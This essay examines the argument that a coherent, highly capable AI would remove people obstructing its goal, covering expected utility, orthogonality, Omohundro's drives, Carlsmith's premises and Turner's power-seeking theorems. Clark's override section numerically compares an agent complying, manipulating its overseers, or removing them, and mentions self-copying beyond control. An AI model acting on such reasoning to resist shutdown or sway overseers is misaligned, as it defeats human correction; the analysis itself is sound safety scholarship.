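# Does a coherent and very capable agent pursue its goal at any cost, including destroying obstacles?

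## Goals, expected utility and the meaning of "coherent" and "capable"

One of several arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe starts from two properties an engineer might well want in a machine, consistent preferences and great ability. According to this argument, a machine with both will remove whatever lowers its chance of success, including people, even if it bears them no malice. Critics reply that the argument assumes, rather than proves, that no loss to anyone else would ever be enough to stop such an agent. Much of the disagreement depends on what words such as "goal", "coherent" and "capable" mean. These are ordinary words, but they have fairly exact meanings in decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences bear on choice. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person or a computer program.

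### Final and instrumental goals

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but people file to avoid trouble that would interfere with many other things they want.

The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most humans seem to value their own survival for its own sake. A designer could build a machine that doesn't, but the machine would still often have a reason to keep running, because a future goal is easier to reach if the agent is around to work on it. Survival is a standard example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones. An obstacle is anything whose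 presence or actions reduce how fully an agent can expect to achieve its goal. An agent can want a person out of the way just because that person is an obstacle, without having any final goal that concerns them.

### Expected utility

Agents seldom know for certain what their actions will lead to. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly the agent prefers it. To evaluate an action, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and adds up the results:

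EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

Here A is an action, o ranges over the possible outcomes, and EU(A) is the expected utility of A. According to the theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility.

Which choice has the highest expected utility depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone about to take a long walk with a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but the walker should leave the umbrella at home, because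 taking it would yield 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4.

Decision theorists usually measure those gaps with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok somewhere between. If the traveller finds a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero and the unit are free choices, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. So without further assumptions, we can't compare one agent's utilities with another's, or say whether a two-point loss is larger for one than for the other.

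An agent's utility function represents its preferences, which need not be for money, pleasure or its own interests. A person who would rather give to charity than eat lavish dinners has a utility function, and so does a parent who would die to save a child. What happens to other people affects the agent's expected utility only if the agent has preferences about it, so a loss to others that the agent doesn't care about leaves its expected utility unchanged.

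### Coherence

A coherent agent is one whose preferences fit together well enough that an observer can describe it as maximising expected utility. The agent need not do any sums. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow this description. There are four conditions, or axioms, on how the agent ranks options, where an option may be a definite outcome or a gamble:

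- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so after someone mixes both options with the same chance of some third thing.

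Continuity is probably the least obvious of the four axioms. It implies that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble that risks it, however small the chance. Many people who would say they would never stake their lives for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, even though crossing a street carries a very small chance of death.

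Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks options by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent who violates them can end up paying for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example set in 1955. A new recruit to a university has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the salary is much higher, so she slips the dean $20 to switch the contracts. She then pays another $20 to switch to an associate professorship at $5,500, which she prefers because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money. For the same reason, she pays a third $20 to return to the full professorship. She now has the contract she started with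 and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again. Her preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

The dean can take money even from a recruit with the foresight to stop partway through the offers, by changing their order and announcing them all in advance. He first invites her to pay $20 and keep the full professorship, with no further offers. If she declines, he will offer the associate post, and if she declines that, the assistant post. If she declines all three, she keeps the full professorship for free. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post because she prefers it to the full professorship. At the middle offer, she would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate post. So her first choice is between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. If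 she prefers the full professorship by more than $20, she pays, even though she foresees the whole scheme and could have kept the full professorship for nothing.

It is disputed how far arguments of this kind apply to real agents. But even an agent that satisfies all four axioms could want almost anything, because the axioms only restrict how its preferences fit together, not what they are for. A machine that wants above all to cure malaria can be as coherent as one that wants above all to make paperclips.

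### Capability

A capable agent reliably finds and carries out effective plans across many situations. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, adopt a similar definition from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Bostrom uses "intelligence" in much the same way, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest "supercapability" as a better label than "superintelligence" for the extreme case, because arguments about catastrophe require only that the system be very good at the relevant tasks, not that it be conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires.

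Coherence and capability are separate properties. A beginner at chess may consistently rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, yet lose every game. The recruit in the dean's office may be a brilliant chemist even with inconsistent preferences.

An agent can be coherent and capable without being good. For capability, the usual reason given is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

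The thesis concerns what is possible, and by itself it gives no reason to think that capable machines will probably have bad goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* states it modestly, as the claim that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends what he describes as a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible in our universe as well as possible in theory.

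Some philosophers doubt even the modest version of the thesis. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that it may hold for skill at means-ends reasoning, but they argue that a machine would need a richer kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, one that includes the ability to reflect on its goals. Such a machine should be able to see that paperclips are not worth the trouble. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that being able to revise a goal is different from having a motive to do so. A machine whose only final goal is paperclips might write the best ethics papers in the world, but by the standard of that goal, giving it up would be a mistake because fewer paperclips would result. Bales and colleagues add that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without such moral self-examination.

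Another objection, from metaethics, is that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. Dung grants all three premises for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion. The supposed link between judgement and motivation is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, someone who accepts the link should conclude that the machine never made a genuine moral judgement, but that would not protect anyone from it.

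A more recent criticism, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)*, is that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence has values built into it, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This barely weakens a claim about which minds are possible, but it does count against moving quickly from "possible" to "likely". The best evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to adjust its behaviour to earn a higher score. Dung points out that engineers can train systems to excel at almost any scoring rule, including pointless ones. Bales and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded points instead of winning, and the system steered in circles collecting points. Dung leaves open whether such a wide choice of scoring rules could also produce the very broad abilities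 of a superintelligence. If it could not, great capability would place some limits on goals. The modest version of the thesis, that great capability does not guarantee good goals, still seems secure enough to build on, and the argument about ruthless agents needs no more than that at this stage.

### The road and the household

Suppose an agent's final goal is to build a road, but a household living on the route refuses to leave. The household is an obstacle, and getting past the house is an instrumental goal. Having no road has a utility of 0, and an unobstructed road, the one the agent would have built if nobody lived there, has a utility of 100. The agent has three ways to proceed, and we assume for now that each is certain to work.

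| Outcome | Utility to the agent |
|---|---|
| Unobstructed road (not available) | 100 |
| Demolish the house with the people inside | 99 |
| Build a detour around the house | 97 |
| Buy the household out | 95 |

The numbers mean the same thing as the traveller's. A value of 97 for the detour means that the agent finds it exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% chance of the unobstructed road and a 3% chance of no road at all. They describe only this agent's preferences, so we can't meaningfully compare the two points it would lose by taking the detour with what the household would lose in the demolition.

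The table already includes every loss that matters to the agent. Demolition might score one point less than the unobstructed road only because clearing the rubble takes time. In that case the deaths don't count at all, and the agent is indifferent to the household, meaning that it gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to them. Or the deaths might count, but for less than a point. Either way, 99 is the highest value available, so an agent that maximises expected utility will demolish the house.

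That conclusion follows from the numbers by arithmetic. A different agent, equally coherent and capable, might put demolition at 40, or far below 0, and build the detour. Two questions remain open: whether being coherent and very capable makes an agent more likely to put demolition at 99 than at 40, and whether demolition would really have as few downsides for an agent as in the table.

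## The argument that a capable agent removes people who are in its way

Some researchers think that for a powerful enough AI system, removing people could easily be the best option available, as demolition is for the road agent. Joseph Carlsmith has set out the related argument about seeking power in six premises, but few writers have numbered the steps of this one. It needs five:

1. The agent is coherent.
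2. It is very capable.
3. Its goal gives people no weight.
4. People lower its expected success.
5. It can remove them, and removing them beats every alternative.

So the agent removes them.

The conclusion follows from coherence and premise 5 alone, because a coherent agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. The other three premises are reasons to expect that removal would be that option. Great capability lets an agent remove people using few resources. An agent that gives people no weight loses nothing by their deaths as such, and it has something to gain if they lower its chance of success. But these reasons don't prove premise 5. An agent could be able to kill a person who hinders it, not care about them, and still do better by paying them or working around them.

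### The chess robot and its successors

Much of the argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their goals. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In a talk the same year, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that without very careful design the robot would resist any attempt to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would do so because it can't play chess when it is off, and more computing power would help it play better.

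Omohundro gave a reason to expect the robot to be coherent: he argued that an AI system able to modify itself would look for flaws in its own preferences, such as a cycle like the university recruit's, and repair them unless the repair took too many resources. He said little about people, except that a system in search of resources does not "particularly a priori care about who you hurt".

Omohundro (2013) gives a later version of the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives*. He reasons that a future in which someone has unplugged the robot has very low utility for it, so it will adopt the instrumental goal of preventing that. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will adopt the further goal of stopping the roboticist permanently. He argues that it will be willing to kill because "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight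 to murder".

This explains why the robot would not object to killing, but not why killing would work better than alternatives such as moving to another building. Omohundro himself notes that a system could protect itself by spreading copies across many locations, and could get resources by trade as well as by theft or murder. A system facing imprisonment might also agree to add respect for the law to its goals. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to the claim that a robot whose goal is good chess should try to keep itself running. That claim is much harder to dispute, but it does not show that the robot would kill anyone.

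In the argument's most quoted line, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of catastrophe from AI, wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". In this version of the argument, the AI has a reason to kill people even if they don't threaten it or know it exists.

Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a talk in Munich in which he imagined giving a machine a goal that sounds benevolent, to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The machine might give the entire population tumours so that it could run trials in parallel. In a statement reproduced by the research group AI Impacts, Russell says that if an outcome has n variables and the machine's objective depends on only k of them, the machine will often set the others to extreme values. In the cancer case,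 the objective includes the speed of the cure but omits how many people fall ill, so even a slightly faster cure would justify any number of tumours.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, attributes the danger to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In his view, a highly competent machine with an incomplete description of what people want is enough to cause catastrophe.

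In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares assumes that an AI is completely indifferent to people and asks why it would kill them. He doesn't argue for this assumption there, although he says that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. He and Yudkowsky argue for it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence to want matter and energy for its own "weird and alien ends" instead of for people.

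*IABIED Book Review* divides the book's case into four claims: general intelligence is extremely powerful, superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, giving it acceptable goals is extremely difficult, and a superintelligence without such goals would cause human extinction. The last claim depends on premises 4 and 5, but the reviewer assumes it for lack of a good counterargument and instead examines at length whether acceptable goals are difficult to achieve.

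| Premise | How proponents treat it | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is coherent | Omohundro argues for it; Soares leaves it tacit | What coherence requires of an agent |
| It is very capable | Usually stated as a condition | Whether high capability requires ruthlessness |
| Its goal gives people no weight | Stated, sometimes as an assumption | Goals that set no limit, and goals that do; The objection that pursuit at all costs is assumed |
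| People lower its expected success | Stated, for several different reasons | Destroying an obstacle compared with avoiding, paying or ignoring it |
| Removal is possible and beats every alternative | The possibility is usually stated; the comparison is mostly tacit | Destroying an obstacle compared with avoiding, paying or ignoring it |

Even fairly careful summaries of this argument tend not to compare destroying people with the alternatives. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* says that a superhuman system would have reason to destroy humanity because people oppose its goals and therefore threaten them. A threat is a reason to respond, but destruction is only one possible response. AI Impacts describes the overall argument as suggestive but not watertight. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that catastrophe doesn't require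 a hostile machine, but insist that each step towards it needs its own evidence.

### Four ways people can matter to an indifferent agent

Proponents give several reasons why an agent that doesn't care about people might still kill them, often without distinguishing them. People might matter to such an agent in four ways.

People can be obstacles to an agent because they can block its task or switch it off, like a household on the route of a planned road or a roboticist with a hand on the plug. This gives the agent a reason to act against them only while they are able and inclined to interfere. It no longer has that reason if the roboticist changes their mind or can't reach the plug.

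People who have built one superintelligence can probably build another, which may give the first a reason to remove them. Soares grants that humanity alone might be no match for the first AI, but a second AI could be. He thinks that killing everyone would be easier for the first AI than making all of its infrastructure strong enough to withstand a rival, or monitoring people who are trying to avoid detection. Unlike most versions of the argument, this one compares removing people with the alternatives, though only briefly.

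**An agent could use people as material or energy.** Yudkowsky points out that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. In Russell's cancer example, the machine needs patients as test subjects. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The sun holds vastly more energy than all life on Earth, but an agent can use both, and it gains by harvesting living things as long as they yield more energy than the harvest takes.

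An AI might kill people as bystanders. If it surrounded the sun with energy collectors, everyone on Earth would freeze, whether or not the AI had any use for their bodies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a supplement to their book. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered because some people want land and timber, even though many others care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wants them dead.

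Premise 4 fits some of these cases better than others. People who could obstruct the agent or create a rival lower its expected success by what they might do. People it could use as material lower it only in the sense that the agent could put their atoms to better use. Bystanders don't lower it at all. They die because the agent would have to give something up to protect them, and it has no reason to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a superintelligence would have to give up only a little to leave people alone. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disputes with Soares whether an AI would care enough to give up even that much.

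A little concern for people might protect them in some cases and not in others. An agent that cared very slightly about people might spare bystanders if that delayed its projects only a little. It might still kill the same people if it thought they were about to build a rival that could defeat it, because it could then lose everything by sparing them.

People can also be useful to an agent, which gives it a reason to keep them alive. Soares doubts that this would protect anyone for long. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. He argues that once an AI could turn a person's atoms into a better worker or trading partner, it would do that instead of trading with the person. Until then, however, an agent that depends on people would lose their help by removing them.

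### Clark's override argument

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, develops the obstacle case in more detail than earlier writers and includes what the agent stands to lose. His subject is the human power to override an AI system, by shutting it down, limiting it or changing its goal. Suppose an agent would achieve X* on average if nobody ever used that power. Let v be the probability that someone does use it, and L the average loss to the goal if they do. Then the agent's expected attainment is:

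X* − vL

If v goes up while everything else stays the same, the agent can expect to achieve less, whether its goal is making paperclips or proving theorems. Clark therefore needs to claim only that the agent's situation meets a few conditions, not that most goals have some property.

First, the goal must take time, and the agent must need to keep running, with the same goal, to finish it. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Second, achieving the goal must not depend on people living and doing well. Third, the agent must treat the goal as settled, by which Clark means that it doesn't expect an override to teach it anything about its goal or to catch mistakes it would otherwise make. Clark admits that, given these conditions, the result is nearly true by definition.

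How the agent should respond to the override is much less obvious. Clark compares four options: the agent can comply and accept the risk, make itself indispensable so that people don't want to stop it, influence people so that they are less likely to stop it, or remove them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose X* is 100 and there is a 10% chance of an override that would make the agent lose 80. If it complies, it can expect 100 − 0.1 × 80 = 92.

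Removing people would eliminate the risk of an override, but people also supply the agent with electricity, hardware and maintenance. If the agent would lose 10 points without those, then even removal that used no resources and was certain to succeed would leave it with 90, so it should comply. A more self-sufficient agent might lose only 2 points, which makes successful removal worth 98. Assume, as Clark does, that people notice every failed attempt, and that they respond by stopping the agent, leaving it with 0. Removal is then worth 0.9 × 98 = 88.2 points on average if it has a 90% chance of success, which is worse than complying, and 93.1 if it has a 95% chance, which is better.

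The agent may do better still by persuading people. Suppose a campaign subtracts 1 point, has no chance of provoking an override, and has a 60% chance of cutting the risk of one from 10% to 5%. Success recovers 4 points, so the campaign yields 92 + 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 93.4. An agent with these options would leave people alive and try to change their minds.

Clark therefore concludes only that the agent has an incentive to reduce the override. Whether it removes its overseers, influences them or does neither depends on what it would lose by each option, which the argument doesn't establish. He points out that employees and companies face the same kind of choice about their own overseers. They almost never do away with them, but they often lobby them, withhold information from them, or become too important to replace. This worries Clark because an AI system that did the same could leave people formally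 in charge but unable to stop it.

Greater capability makes removal more attractive, since a more capable agent is more likely to succeed and depends less on what people supply. But greater capability presumably makes persuasion more effective too, so capability alone doesn't determine which option the agent would prefer. Clark also warns that his comparison covers only a single round of choice. A patient agent could first use influence to weaken people's defences and then remove them, or it could copy itself to computers that nobody else controls and make the override irrelevant without attacking anyone.

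According to Clark, a goal that required people to flourish would rule out killing everyone, but it might not rule out manipulating the comparatively few people who have the power to override the agent. A goal can also mention human welfare without requiring any humans to exist. For example, an agent that wanted only to minimise human suffering could achieve its goal if there were no humans.

The incentive can reverse if the agent is unsure what its goal should be and regards people as a good source of information about it. Such an agent would want to keep the override, because someone trying to use it would be evidence that the agent was doing the wrong thing. An agent that is sure of its goal but expects people to catch its errors has a similar reason to keep the override. Clark conjectures that AI systems will treat their goals as settled by default, but he accepts that the evidence so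 far is inconclusive.

### Two readings of "at any cost"

A coherent agent does not pursue its goal "at any cost" if that means ignoring every loss. Any loss that its own preferences register lowers the expected utility of a plan that incurs it, so the agent can hold back without any sympathy for people. If demolishing the house would use up so much fuel and machinery that its value fell from 99 to 96, the road agent would build the detour at 97. The self-sufficient agent in the override example complies when its chance of successful removal is 90% because a failed attempt would ruin its project.

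The disputed claim is about losses to others that the agent's preferences don't take into account. If the road agent is indifferent to the household and loses a point only because of the rubble, then demolition is worth 99 points to it whether four people live in the house or four thousand. The deaths alone would never stop it, though other people could still deter it by linking them to something it does care about, for example by threatening to tear up the road if anyone dies.

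Even a very small concern for people would change that. Suppose each death lowered the value of demolition by 0.01 points. The agent would still demolish a house with four people inside, since 98.96 is more than 97. With more than 200 people inside, demolition would be worth less than 97, and the agent would build the detour.

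## How the argument differs from the one about seeking power

The road agent demolishes one house because it blocks one route. If the household moved away, the agent would have no reason to harm them. A better-known argument for catastrophic risk from AI concerns agents that seek things like money, computing power or influence because these help with almost any goal. The two arguments have different premises, and most of the published criticism is about power, but some writers treat them as one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, for example, lists "the elimination of obstacles" next to power and self-preservation in its summary of the goals that supposedly help with every other goal.

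### Bostrom's thesis and Carlsmith's six premises

Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Later writers tend to treat all of these as forms of power.

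Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds the fullest version of the argument on this idea. He makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, and sets a deadline of 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, hacking or military strategy. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.
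2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that sometimes would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, and together do something like a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
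6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. In Carlsmith's version, if such a system plans in pursuit of a goal its designers didn't intend, we should expect some of its plans to involve unintended power-seeking, because power is useful for nearly everything. He calls this an empirical claim that could turn out false. One objection is that most humans plan ahead without trying to dominate anyone. Carlsmith replies that this reflects their circumstances, since most people who wouldn't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company would still cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

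### Changing the goal to tell the arguments apart

One can tell which argument applies by imagining the agent with a different final goal and asking whether it would still have a reason to do the same thing. An agent that wanted to prove theorems would have no reason to demolish the house on the road's route, but it could still use more computers. The reason to demolish the house comes from a particular goal meeting a particular obstacle, whereas many goals give an agent a reason to acquire computers.

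Russell's cancer machine, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials in parallel, causes enormous harm without seeking power. Its reason for harming people disappears if its goal changes. Carlsmith gives a milder example, in which an AI system runs the electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its goal, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. He thinks such harm is easier to limit, because the system has only the influence people already gave it and won't resist when they step in. That seems right for the grid, but it is less reassuring for Russell's machine, which could finish the damage before anyone stepped in. However, that machine can already reach every living person, which raises the question of how it got that ability without seeking power.

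Power can also be harmless. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them proposed something else, the others would defer. So each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, since one agent can then get its way only if the others can't prevent it.

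Removing people is sometimes a way of keeping power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect conflict, which is that people may threaten an AI system's survival or its access to resources. The roboticist about to unplug the chess robot is an obstacle to its next game, but a robot with almost any other goal would have the same reason to stop the roboticist. Both arguments lead to the same prediction in this case, so they are easy to confuse.

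Seeking power can be hard to distinguish from removing obstacles, as an experiment that Carlsmith describes shows. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to lock ramps in place before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith presents this as a rudimentary case of acquiring resources, but it looks at least as much like removing an obstacle. As he notes, the ramps were of no obvious direct use to the hiders, who locked them because the seekers could use them to get over the walls.

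### Why most goals favour staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove that agents tend to seek power. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's action in each state determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy, a rule for what to do in every state, is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

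In an invented example, a robot can either shut down and stay off forever, or enter a building and settle in the workshop or the library. It maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters. If being off is worth 3, the workshop 2 and the library 1, the robot shuts itself down.

Now keep the three numbers but change which state gets which. There are six ways to do this:

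| Off | Workshop | Library | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the building |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the building |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the building |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the building |

Entering the building is best in four rows and shutting down in two. To see why entering must be best at least as often, take any row in which shutting down is best and swap the numbers for "off" and "workshop". The workshop now has the highest number, so the robot should enter the building. This pairs every row in which shutting down is best with one in which entering is best. The two rows in which the library has the highest number are left over, which gives entering the building a strict majority.

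Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of lasting situations contains a relabelled copy of another, then at least half of the permutations of any reward function favour the larger set, leaving ties aside. Shutdown is a single situation that the agent can never leave, and most environments offer many other lasting situations, so for most permutations an optimal agent avoids shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, their example, the player can reach thousands of lasting situations by staying alive and only one by dying at once. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

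"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while an agent that can settle in the better of two can expect 2/3. By this definition, surviving is a way of seeking power because it keeps more states within the agent's reach.

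The majority can be much larger than four to two. If ten different numbers are assigned to being off and nine other places to settle, shutdown is best for only one permutation in ten. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthen "at least half" to at least three-quarters for one small environment. They also suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

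The proof covers only optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent can see everything relevant. It also counts every permutation equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice. The tendency it establishes sometimes favors leaving things alone. If a robot has to cross a room with a vase in it, its optimal policy will tend not to break the vase straight away, because that would remove options. But we couldn't use this tendency to predict what a robot with one particular goal would do if the vase stood in its way.

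### Thorstad's three criticisms

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem can't support the argument about power. He distinguishes what would help an agent achieve its goals from what the agent will pursue, and points out that even showing that agents will pursue power isn't enough. Carlsmith's conclusion requires many agents to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

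His first criticism is that the theorem supports a different premise. Resistance to shutdown usually comes up late in the argument, as a reply to the objection that people could simply switch a dangerous system off. It doesn't show that the system would be dangerous to begin with. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want for a good purpose such as saving the whales.

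A defender can reply that the theorem doesn't presuppose a dangerous goal. In the model, an agent with innocent goals would usually avoid shutdown too, so it would come into conflict with anyone who wanted to turn it off. But the theorem doesn't establish how far the agent would take that conflict. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. This criticism seems to me correct about the theorem.

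Thorstad next asks what would happen if designers replaced the single off state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 98 states and the building still had two rooms, Dreamland would be best for 98% of permutations of a hundred different numbers. If a defender of the theorem accepts that most agents would go there, then there is an easy way to make them safe. If the defender instead says that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to what agents will do, and the result about shutdown is also in doubt.

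The best answer to Dreamland is probably to compare options without relabelling them, as one of Tarsney's definitions does. On this definition, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it could bring about everything from the first that it could from the second, and more. An agent that stays on can usually get roughly the same future as if it were off, by doing nothing. It therefore gives up no options by surviving, whatever its goal. Dreamland doesn't count as more powerful than the building, however many sheep it contains, because the agent can't reach the workshop from there. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the definition doesn't rank those.

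The third and deepest criticism is that an agent acts on the values it has, and facts about permutations of those values don't predict what it will do. The robot that values being off at 3 shuts itself down, even though it would have kept running under four of the six permutations. To get a prediction, one must also assume that the robot could easily have ended up with one of the other permutations. Thorstad doubts this for any agent with a reasonable education. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had those numbers the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more permutations that favour crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

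Turner has come to partly accept this criticism. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. His later work relies on what he calls retargetability, which roughly means that the same decision procedure would steer towards different outcomes if someone changed its goal. He says the results then cover agents that settle for a good enough plan, and policies produced by some kinds of training. This answers the complaint that no real agent is optimal. But the argument still counts how many possible goals lead to seeking power, so it doesn't establish which goal a given system will have.

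Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár come closer to an answer. According to Clark's summary, they consider only goals consistent with an agent's training, and argue that an agent with such a goal would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assume that training produces some goal of this kind, and they did not test their argument with an experiment. Settling the question would require evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

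### What survives if goals are random

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow grants the defenders of convergence the assumption that Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires come at random from all possible desires, and asks which of her choices we could predict better than chance.

For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. With more options, or with a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases:

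- *Leaving less to chance.* If an act could lead to many different outcomes, its expected utility averages over them and tends to fall somewhere in the middle. An act with a sure result is more often either the best option or the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances of choosing the three available acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
- *Keeping her present desires.* If Sia keeps them, she will later choose what she now prefers. If she changes them, she may not. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, where they argue that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.
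- *Having more choices later.* Suppose Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. She is as likely to prefer today's prize as any single later one, but it is much less likely to beat all of them. If there are ten prizes, it has a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite.
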